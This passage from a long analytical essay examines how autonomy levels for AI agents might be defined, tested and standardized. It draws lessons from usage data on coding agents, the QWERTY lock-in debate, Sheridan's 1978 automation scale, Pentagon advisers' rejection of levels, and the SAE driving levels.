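Interface argues that neither side should escape all liability. A user who bore none at level 5 might deploy agents carelessly, and a developer should provide oversight that suits how people behave. A court could therefore disregard a button that no reasonable person would read before clicking. That seems right, but the court would then be judging the screen and the user's habits, and the agent's level would do very little to determine who is liable.

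Other lawyers start from the interaction between user and agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes cases in which the user employed the agent purely as a tool, the two planned together, or the agent deviated on its own. Ordinary law on defective products and warnings covers the tool cases, and joint planning falls under the test for how much control a client had over an independent contractor. The same agent could therefore fall under different rules from one day to the next. In *Position*, a companion paper that shares authors with the liability scale, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues treat autonomy, complexity and adaptability as separate properties and ask who was best able to prevent the harm. These approaches are harder to game by adding a button. Their drawback is that an insurer must set a premium before the interactions happen, whereas it can look up an agent's level in advance.

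### Reading the code

An assessor could also inspect an agent's code without running it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* did this for ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents. It graded each application low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, its environment, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how well people can observe it. Many of the clues in the code are single settings, such as the one that determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

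The raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was similar on human involvement (0.65) but poor on actions (0.30), the attribute that bears most directly on damage. The score for actions was low partly because developers can add their own tools outside the toolkit. Ten applications are also too few to support firm conclusions.

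Even the human-involvement grades are hard to interpret. The applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that involves a person, while the rest run alone. Yet the agreed scores put Dream Team in the high-autonomy band and GraphRAG in the low one. The researchers wondered whether an agent that asks for approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click.

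Inspecting an agent's code is cheap and safe, and can be done before release. It also identifies the design choices that, according to Feng and colleagues, make up an agent's autonomy. But they object that code alone doesn't capture how users and agents interact. Access is another obstacle, since 23 of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index are fully closed-source.

### Watching people use agents

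The largest body of evidence on how autonomously people use AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions. The data covers whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and single actions from thousands of customers of its public API, through which other firms' software uses its models.

The median uninterrupted stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that changes in users and the product contributed along with better models.

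Experience changed how people supervised the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in. The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

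Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 actions on its API from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores are some of the first evidence from real use on whether risk rises with autonomy, and in these two cases the more autonomous work was less risky.

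But the scores are rough. Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound on the share of actions with a person in the loop. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some of the riskiest actions were real or only tests. The data cover one company's models over a few months.

### One product at several levels

The usage data make it hard to assign Claude Code a level. By default, it asks before each action, which is close to level 1. With automatic approval on, the user can still interrupt, so it falls between levels 4 and 5. Two people using the same product with the same model can therefore be near opposite ends of the scale. One person may also move along the scale fairly quickly, since a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions put average use at 20 hours a week.

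Other products vary as much. Staufer and colleagues placed ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents, is at levels 1 to 3 while an employee sets up an agent and level 5 once that agent runs on automatic triggers. Staufer and colleagues warn that when one chat window covers several levels, users may not realize when a request will set off real actions.

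If a certificate stated only the maximum level, most of these products would be rated 4 or 5, and a buyer would learn little about how employees would use them. Certification would have more effect if vendors had to remove settings above the certified level. For Claude Code, a level 4 certificate might mean removing full automatic approval, which experienced users choose in more than 40% of their sessions. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It counted the interruptions but not the mistakes they caught, so its data can't show whether making users approve actions again would prevent damage or only slow them down.

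## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over lock-in

A badly defined autonomy level in a certificate or a liability rule does lasting damage only if it is impractical to replace. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how often standards become this hard to replace, and their usual example is QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout.

### How one keyboard won

The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which traced the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, but the United States still had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival typewriters that avoided the jamming problem soon came with other layouts. One of these, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a home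 row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices wanted machines that available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had. Each new QWERTY machine or typist therefore made QWERTY a better choice for the next learner or buyer. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but trained typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David called these three conditions technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversibility of investment, and concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

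### Arthur's model

W. Brian Arthur, another Stanford economist, showed how chance could decide such a contest. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) set out his model, which was later the basis of a much-cited article. Two technologies compete for buyers, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Each buyer takes whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it, and each adoption makes that technology worth more to the next buyer.

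Autonomy scales could spread in the same way. Suppose half the companies in a market build agents and half insure them. With no other users, the user-role scale is worth 12 to a builder and 5 to an insurer, while the task scale is worth 5 to a builder and 12 to an insurer. Each company that already uses a scale adds 2 to its value for later arrivals. A new insurer therefore chooses the user-role scale once that scale leads by at least four users. With four users against none, for example, the user-role scale is worth 5 + 8 = 13 to the insurer, and the task scale is worth 12. From then on, every new company chooses the user-role scale, so its lead keeps growing.

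Until one scale leads by four, each arriving company is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. The contest lasts 16 arrivals on average, and each scale has a 50% chance of winning. But if the first two companies happen to be builders, the user-role scale's chance rises to 75%.

The winner need not be the better technology. If one option is worth more at the start but the other would improve faster with use, buyers who consider only today's value will keep choosing the first, and the second will never get the use it needs to improve. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily change the outcome. A small subsidy for the loser fails because the gap it would have to cover widens with every adoption.

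In the model, both technologies can also survive if the value of extra users levels off. That seems plausible for autonomy scales. A dental clinic gains a lot when other clinics and their insurers use its scale, but probably very little when software companies do, so dentistry and coding could keep separate scales indefinitely.

### What the typing tests found

Arthur's model shows that a worse technology can win, but whether QWERTY is worse depends on how fast people type on it. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to its best-known rival, the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout appeared to pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

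Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy's report and described its faults in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason magazine. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words per minute, or 75%. Another 18 typists, who started at 29 words per minute, took further training on QWERTY and improved by only 28%.

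But the report measured the two groups' improvement differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but used the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists. Averaging raised the QWERTY typists' measured starting speed and lowered their measured final speed. The change at the start alone cut their measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

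Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, produced the strongest evidence against Dvorak's layout in a 1956 test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Strong retrained ten government typists on the Dvorak layout for four hours a day, and they needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training while ten QWERTY typists of matching skill began a parallel course on their own keyboards. The Dvorak group improved more slowly. Strong concluded that retraining would never repay its cost, and recommended that the government give its typists more QWERTY practice.

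This design suits an employer deciding what to do with experienced staff. It is weaker evidence about which layout is better for a beginner, because the Dvorak typists had old habits to overcome. The groups were also small. Dvorak's supporters also say that Strong had a personal grudge against Dvorak and had publicly opposed new layouts before the study, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

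In a later test, West (1998) tried to separate the effect of the layout from that of training. Eight experienced QWERTY typists typed common letter pairs on both keyboards, and Dvorak was 4.0% better. If a typist needs 100 hours to regain the old speed and then types 4% faster, it takes about 2,500 hours of typing to make up those 100 hours. That is more than a year of full-time typing, or nearly seven years at an hour a day. QWERTY may therefore be slightly worse than Dvorak, but most people who already know it may still be right to keep it.

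### When lock-in is a mistake

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) sorts the lasting effects of early choices by whether anyone could have done better. An effect is harmless if the option that persists is as good as any other. It is regrettable if the option turns out to be worse but nobody could have known that when choosing it. It is remediable if people chose or kept the worse option even though a better one was knowable and worth its cost. Only remediable effects are avoidable mistakes. If retraining had paid for itself in ten days, keeping QWERTY would have been such a mistake, but an advantage of 4% probably doesn't make it one.

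The same test applies to autonomy scales. If a committee adopts a scale that an unforeseen kind of agent later makes useless, the result is regrettable. But if the scale fails because assessors can't tell level 3 from level 4, the mistake was remediable, because a few weeks of trial ratings would have exposed the problem.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that remediable mistakes are common in markets. They examined a numerical example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B becomes the better choice for everyone once more than 30 people use it. Buyers who know this and expect a large market will choose B from the start. If nobody knows it, choosing A is regrettable but not remediable. If a few people know it, they can profit by buying the rights to B and paying the first users to adopt it. With 100 expected users, the owner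 of B could spend up to 2,090 this way and the owner of A only 1,450, so B should win.

Their historical example is the home video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS, a rival format with longer tapes, launched there in 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets to see how often people would stay with an inferior product, and found no cases in which they did.

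These corrections would be weaker for an autonomy scale. Anyone can copy five levels out of a published paper, as the TrustX framework did, so whoever paid the first users to adopt a better scale might never recover the money. The faults of a scale are also harder to see. People who bought a one-hour video recorder soon noticed that it couldn't tape a whole film, but a company using a poor autonomy scale may never find out which accidents a better one would have prevented.

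### Staying too long and leaving too soon

Users may stay with an old standard even if they would all be better off with a new one. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that this can happen when firms don't know one another's preferences. Each would switch if the others did, but waits for someone else to go first. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they added that when a transition has to be gradual, the earliest to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. For example, the first insurer to adopt a new autonomy scale would have to re-rate every agent it covers, because its customers' certificates would still use the old levels. Farrell and Saloner call the resulting delay "excess inertia".

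They also describe the opposite problem, "excess momentum", in which the move to a new standard strands the people who still use the old one. A new firm picks whichever scale suits it best and has no reason to consider the loss to a competitor with 200 agents certified on the old scale. If enough new firms do this, the old certificates lose their value, and their holders may lose more in total than the new firms gain. Whether a scale survives is therefore poor evidence of how good it is.

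A government can avoid the wait for others to switch by moving everyone at once. Sweden switched its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one day in 1967, which no group of drivers could have done on their own. Typists had no authority that could move them all to a new keyboard, but a legislature can change an autonomy scale written into law for all its users. It still has to agree on the change and find time for it.

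### Standardizing before or after the experiments

*Standardization and experimentation* (Choi, 1996) examines when an industry should standardize if it doesn't yet know which technology is best. Standardizing first brings the benefits of compatibility sooner but risks locking in the wrong technology, which experimenting first makes less likely. This trade-off is close to Collingridge's dilemma, and in Choi's model neither course is better in general.

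An example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a committee is choosing an autonomy scale for six one-year periods. A good scale brings a benefit of 10 a year, and a poor one a loss of 2. Today's scale has a 50% chance of being good. If it is poor, a good alternative exists, but the committee doesn't yet know which.

If a year of testing would identify the good scale, waiting is worth five good years, or 50. If the committee adopts today's scale, it finds out during the first year whether the scale is good. Half the time it is, and the committee gets six good years, worth 60. Otherwise the committee loses 2 in the first year, switches, and gets five good years, for 48 minus the switching cost. The average is 54 minus half the switching cost, which is at least the 50 from waiting only if switching costs 8 or less.

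The table gives the expected total over the six years under different assumptions.

| What the committee can learn and change | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Testing identifies the good scale, and switching costs 8 | 50 | 50 |
| Testing identifies the good scale, and switching costs 20 | 44 | 50 |
| Testing identifies the good scale, and switching is prohibitively expensive | 24 | 50 |
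| Waiting teaches nothing, and switching is prohibitively expensive | 24 | 20 |
| Only use identifies the good scale, and switching costs 8 | 50 | 40 |

The decision therefore depends on the switching cost and on how much the committee can learn without putting the scale into use. A high switching cost alone does not justify waiting. In the fourth row, the committee can never correct a mistake, but it should still adopt the scale now, because waiting a year would not reduce the risk of a mistake and would lose a year of possible benefits.

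The tests don't have to be very good to justify waiting. When switching scales would never be worthwhile, waiting is better than adopting now if a year of testing raises the committee's chance of picking the good scale from 50% to 57%. The choice also depends on how much damage a poor scale does. If the damage were 10 a year, as it might be when the scale decides which products are legal, adopting now would match waiting for a conclusive test only if switching were free. If the damage were greater and the committee could neither learn nor switch, it would do better to adopt no scale.

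Researchers could learn a lot about autonomy levels for AI agents without a shared standard. They could test whether raters agree and, if companies shared the records, compare the ratings of agents involved in past accidents with those of similar agents that had none. But they can't easily learn in advance how developers will design around a boundary, or how a court will interpret "consequential actions", because nobody has much reason to exploit or dispute a definition until money depends on it. A trial with one insurer or public agency might reveal some of this before many contracts refer to the levels.

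The design of the standard can also lower the switching cost. Gaynor and Bradner (2001), in *The Real Options Approach to Standardization*, argued that when a market is uncertain, a modular standard is worth more because people can replace one part without disturbing the rest. An autonomy standard might define "asks a person before acting" in one document and number the levels in another. If the numbering worked badly and had to be replaced, a contract that used only the definition would not need to change.

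### Whether categories lock in as keyboards do

In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) extended the argument from machines to organizations, comparing their communication codes to durable capital assets. An autonomy scale would be such a code. A supplier's certificate, a customer's contract and an insurer's form are easier to use together if they refer to the same levels, so each new user makes the scale more useful to the others.

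But people can learn new categories much faster than a new keyboard layout. Strong's typists needed more than 100 hours to regain their old speed, whereas a procurement officer could read five new definitions in an afternoon. A product can also carry both an old and a new level for a few years. If habit were the only obstacle, replacing an autonomy scale would be fairly easy.

Old records are a bigger obstacle to changing a rating scale than to changing a keyboard layout. A letter typed on a QWERTY machine is still readable after its author switches to Dvorak, but an agent rated level 3 on an old scale has no obvious level on a new one. Autonomy levels don't convert as neatly as Fahrenheit does to Celsius, as shown by the coding agent that was level 4 on the user-role scale and level 3 on the task scale. Somebody would have to reassess each agent, and many of the older ones would no longer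 be running. This is a problem for anyone who wants evidence before settling on a scale. It may take years of accident records, sorted by level, to show whether higher levels are more dangerous, and those records would make the scale harder to abandon.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied how categories become settled in this way in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). One of their main cases is the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes that health officials use to record causes of death. Once a classification is part of forms, software and training, the people who use it hardly notice it until they meet a case that doesn't fit. Changing it can also make new records hard to compare with older ones. If a revision moves some deaths from one code to another, a disease may seem to become more common even though only the coding has changed.

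International committees, however, revised the disease classification about once a decade for most of the twentieth century, although hospitals, governments and researchers all depended on it. The changes still took effort, but because they were regular, users could expect them and statisticians could prepare to connect the old figures with the new. This history suggests that a heavily used set of categories can change if somebody has the job of changing it.

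Bowker and Star also describe how people and classifications adjust to each other over time. This could distort the evidence about autonomy scales. If level 4 brings lower premiums than level 5, developers will add approval screens until their agents qualify, and products will cluster just inside the boundary. A later study might then find that raters agree easily and that agents fall neatly into the levels, because developers had designed the agents to fit. Strong's experiment had a similar weakness, because all of the typists had learned on QWERTY before the comparison. Researchers could test an autonomy scale more fairly by rating agents that developers had not yet designed to fit it.

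## The 1978 automation scale and the Pentagon advisers who rejected levels

The first numbered scale of automation is almost fifty years old, so its history can show whether use alone settles a set of categories. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels in a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Thomas Sheridan ran this research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with money from the Office of Naval Research, according to a report from the Naval Ocean Systems Center. No robot at the time could do such work by itself. Engineers hoped to give a computer some of the operator's jobs and needed words for how much they had handed over.

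### Ten levels for work on the seabed

At level 1, the computer gives no help. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5, it "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". It acts without waiting at levels 7 to 9, which differ only in whether it always reports to the human, reports when asked, or reports when it decides to. At level 10, it "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human".

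That wording dates from 2000, and Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and many other works reproduce it. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes how, at the lowest levels of the 1978 version, the person did everything up to the decision and the computer then carried it out. The meaning of level 1 therefore changed, apparently without causing problems. A change like that in a scale that insurers used would have altered people's premiums.

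The 1978 scale handles one case better than its successors. An agent that announces a software release, waits ten minutes and goes ahead unless somebody stops it belongs at level 6. The user-role scale for AI agents, written 47 years later, has no level for it. But the upper levels of the 1978 scale combine how much an agent may do on its own with how much it reports to people. If a firm's refund agent stops emailing the manager a receipt after each payment and instead keeps a log for anyone who asks, it moves from level 7 to level 8, although it makes the same payments with the same authority.

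Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to computer control implies that more of one means less of the other. But a digital camera can set focus and exposure by itself while leaving the photographer in full control of the picture.

The scale spread anyway. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. In 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration included a table of automation levels in its design standard for equipment. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) still used the ten levels to sort data-analysis tools that share the work with a person. It found only five of the levels in use, and the most autonomous tools acted first and then informed the user.

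### Separate levels for four functions

Sheridan, one of the scale's inventors, co-wrote its best-known revision, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It gave separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Google DeepMind's agentic profile similarly uses several dimensions.

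Suppose the refund agent needs a manager's approval for large payments. One version shows the manager the customer's whole complaint, and another shows only a one-line summary that the agent wrote. The 1978 scale puts both at level 5 for large refunds. The revised scale gives the second version a higher level for analysis, so a buyer can tell that its manager would be approving the agent's reading of the complaint without seeing the original.

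The revision was also more ambitious than the original, which was a vocabulary for describing undersea robotic arms. Parasuraman and colleagues offered designers of almost any system an "objective basis" for choosing what to automate and how far to go.

### Rating the mission as well as the machine

Military robots raised a further problem because the amount of human help a vehicle gets doesn't show how hard its task is. A vehicle that crosses a field of rubble unattended is doing something much harder than one that follows an empty road unattended. In 2003 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, started a project with defence agencies and contractors called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It rated a vehicle on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from human help.

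ALFUS produced a shared vocabulary, and its working group later moved to a committee of SAE International. But military buyers seem never to have routinely required its ratings, most likely because of the work involved. Each rating applied to one kind of mission in one kind of place, so a vehicle that patrolled roads and forests needed at least two. Assessors also had to agree first on how to measure the difficulty of a forest.

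Anyone who wanted a single level also had to combine the three scores. A vehicle that scores 9 for mission, 3 for environment and 3 for independence averages 5, and so does one that scores 3, 3 and 9. The first attempts a complicated mission with people helping throughout and the second does a simple job alone, so a commander would need to staff them very differently.

### Why the Pentagon's advisers gave up on levels

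The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Department of Defense drop levels of autonomy altogether. The board is a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. Its task force thought the armed forces were using too little autonomy, but it had seen the services, and even groups within one service, spend heavily on competing definitions. Slides by the task force's co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), titled *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, state the recommendation as "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

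The task force mainly objected that a vehicle does not operate at a single level. A mission involves many functions, often several at once, and each can divide the work between person and computer differently. For example, a surveillance drone may hold its course without anyone's approval (level 7 or above) while an operator points its camera by hand (level 1), and the division may change again when it lands. The refund agent likewise operates at level 5 for a $500 refund and level 7 for a $50 one.

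The task force also argued that higher levels are not necessarily harder to build. A program that suggests three good plans for sending dozens of aircraft against dozens of targets is only at level 3, but it may be much harder to write than an autopilot that holds altitude at level 7. Planners had nonetheless turned Sheridan's scale into roadmaps in which engineers would master one level before building the next. The task force blamed the planners more than Sheridan for this use of the scale, and described his levels as a vocabulary for the state of the interaction at any moment in a mission.

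According to the task force, the roadmaps led developers to focus on what the computer could do and neglect the screens and tools that would let operators see what it was doing. The resulting systems coped badly with surprises and needed extra staff.

The evidence for this charge is thin. The task force's most striking figure is that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by drones. But it attributed that staffing to a demand for 85 round-the-clock patrols, when planners had expected 20. The military had also rushed unmanned systems into war, with too little time for training. Those pressures could have produced overstaffed and brittle systems even without autonomy levels.

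### What the board proposed instead

In place of levels, the task force proposed a set of questions that a program manager should answer about a design, from three viewpoints. The first is who uses the autonomy, from the person flying one vehicle to the commander of a whole mission. The second is when they use it, since take-off, the main flight and landing may each need a different division of work. The third is the design's trade-offs. Software that finds the best route for expected conditions may fail when conditions change, and software that follows a plan efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer makes sense.

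For the surveillance drone, answering these questions might reveal that the designers had automated the flight but left one commander to compare video from a dozen drones by eye, which no level would show. But the answers fill several pages and have no ranking, so a contract cannot use them to forbid agents above a certain point. The task force was advising people who design and buy vehicles, and it did not ask what threshold a regulator or an insurer should use.

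The Defense Department mostly followed the advice in planning its research. In March 2015, Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* presented the department's $149 million portfolio of autonomy research. It repeated the board's three viewpoints and sorted the work into four technical areas: machine perception and reasoning, interaction with people, teams of machines, and testing. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) defined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision within set boundaries, and grouped the underlying technologies by whether they help a system sense, decide, act or work in a team.

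But the department went back to categories when it needed a rule. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012, four months after the board's report, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is autonomous, and an autonomous weapon that an operator can step in and stop is also human-supervised. The category helps determine whether senior officials must review the weapon before development. These categories avoid the board's main objection because they have no numbers and apply to only one function, selecting and engaging targets. They also separate a human decision beforehand from a human veto, much as levels 5 and 6 did in 1978.

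### The argument among researchers in 2018

Researchers had meanwhile been testing levels in the laboratory. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had thirty people perform a simulated control task at different levels of a related scale. While the computer worked properly, people did best when it carried out the actions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out actions themselves recovered less well. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of what was happening and worse at taking over.

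A 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* addressed whether such findings justified keeping the levels. According to *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), Sheridan wrote in that issue that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and gave the driving levels, a later descendant of the 1978 scale, as an example of levels that did not suit their context.

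That is a fair account of 1978, but it is hard to reconcile with the "objective basis" that Sheridan and two colleagues had offered in 2000. Sheridan seems to have changed position. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes a passage in which Sheridan doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines, and expected design to remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

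Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argued for giving up levels. They noted that only four of the 18 pooled experiments had used anyone other than students, and compared those four with their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. In three of these five studies, the level of automation had no detectable effect on how well people did their main task in routine conditions. As automation rose, performance fell in one of the remaining two and improved in the other. In the nuclear study, the operators' awareness of the situation rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction from the pooled experiments.

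Five studies is a small sample, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also had doubts about the ranking method they had borrowed from Onnasch and colleagues for the comparison. Their table is therefore weak evidence that levels make no difference to professionals, but it does show how little decades of research had revealed about professionals.

Their stronger evidence comes from industry. Several airlines wrote fixed levels into their policies for pilots, then removed them after trying them in training and in flight. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on and off independently, and the combinations did not fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had discussed levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody did.

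David Kaber, whose article opened the issue, agreed that the experiments gave inconsistent results but wanted to revise the levels. He argued that they were convenient, that researchers had nothing better to offer designers, and that describing each level in more detail would help predict human behaviour. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens also defended the approach, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Mica Endsley kept levels as one variable in a larger model. Her slides on that model, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treat the level as a choice for each task that can change as needs change.

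The two camps disagreed about why the predictions had failed. Kaber's extra detail would help if the descriptions were too coarse, but Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the concept itself was wrong. They warned that researchers who kept adding detail would end up describing each system separately, with no general prediction to give a designer. They also rejected the argument that the levels should be kept because nothing had replaced them, since a lack of alternatives does not make a tool's predictions any better. That reply is convincing for safety-critical design, but less so for early sketches, where a rough list of ways to divide the work may be useful even if it predicts nothing. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) recommended the original levels for roughly that purpose, and other methods as the design became more detailed.

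Forty years of use had therefore produced no agreement on the categories, or even on whether to have any. *Levels of What?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) points to an entire literature review of the competing schemes. But the numbered levels were clear enough to test in practice, so the airlines and the drilling engineers could reject them.

Abandoning the levels was also easy, since an airline could rewrite its own policy and the Pentagon could reorganize its research without asking Congress to amend a statute. Testing them was slow. Endsley and Kaber published their experiment 21 years after the scale appeared, and Onnasch and colleagues pooled the results, mostly from students, 36 years after it appeared. Researchers could have tested the levels much sooner on pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators, who had worked with automation throughout those years.

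## How the SAE driving levels were written and revised

Most writers who propose levels for AI agents cite the driving levels as their model. These began with SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), usually called J3016. SAE has revised the document three times and more than tripled its length, but it still has six levels, with the same numbers and nearly the same names. Carmakers and governments around the world adopted the SAE levels, even though some airlines and the Pentagon's advisers abandoned levels.

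### The questions that separate the levels

An engineer can find a driving feature's level by asking who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and reacts to it, who takes over when something fails, and whether the feature works only in certain conditions. Those conditions, such as motorways in dry weather or a few mapped streets, are called its operational design domain. The table gives the answers for each level in the current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

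| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
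| 5, full | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could manage |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is level 1, because the driver still steers. At level 2 the system controls both speed and steering, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At level 4 nobody needs to take over, because the car can stop safely by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on its hazard lights.

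SAE's main distinction is between levels 0 to 2, which it calls "driver support", and levels 3 to 5, which it calls "automated driving". General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but it is only level 2 because they must still watch the road.

Level 5 differs from level 4 only in where the car can drive. SAE International acknowledges that it combined two separate questions, who does the driving and under what conditions, into one scale for simplicity. As a result, a higher level can be easier to build. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE therefore wants people to state the driving conditions, called the operational design domain, along with the level.

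### Two rival scales in 2013

Two government bodies had published scales before SAE did. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) drew up five categories for a study of the legal consequences of automation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, numbered its levels 0 to 4 and offered them as guidance to states considering laws.

SAE's committee compared BASt's categories with NHTSA's levels, talked to both organizations and largely adopted BASt's. According to SAE International's 2016 edition, it did so partly because NHTSA had mixed descriptions of the technology with statements about what it should do, and had applied its levels to whole vehicles. Another reason was that NHTSA had counted features such as stability control, which briefly brakes individual wheels during a skid but leaves the driver doing all the driving.

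SAE's main change to BASt's scale was to add a level at the top. BASt's highest category, "full automation", covered a car that could drive itself and stop safely, but only within set limits. SAE renamed that category "high automation" and kept "full" for a car without such limits. BASt had already used "high" for a car whose driver must be ready to take over, a category SAE called "conditional". For a while, then, German papers used "highly automated" for cars that needed a standby driver, while SAE papers used it for cars that didn't.

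The international carmakers' association soon changed its own version of BASt's levels to match SAE's, including the sixth level. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, used SAE's levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard. NHTSA had dropped its own scale after about three years, before much depended on it.

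SAE had moved early on purpose. Jack Pokrzywa, its manager of ground vehicle standards, argued that the pace of technology "requires engineering standards to be applied much quicker" (SAE International, 2014). The first edition defined only levels 3 to 5 in detail, and these described cars that nobody could yet buy. It treated the lower levels, which described cars already on sale, as points of reference. Nobody could have checked beforehand whether crashes varied with the upper levels, or whether the boundaries between them would suit real products.

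### What a single vocabulary settled

The shared terms resolved several questions that remain unresolved in the scales for AI agents, including what a level describes. SAE assigns a level to a feature while that feature is switched on, so one car can have level 1 cruise control, level 2 motorway assistance, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and level 4 parking. Under the same rule, a coding agent with an approval switch would have one level with approvals on and another with them off.

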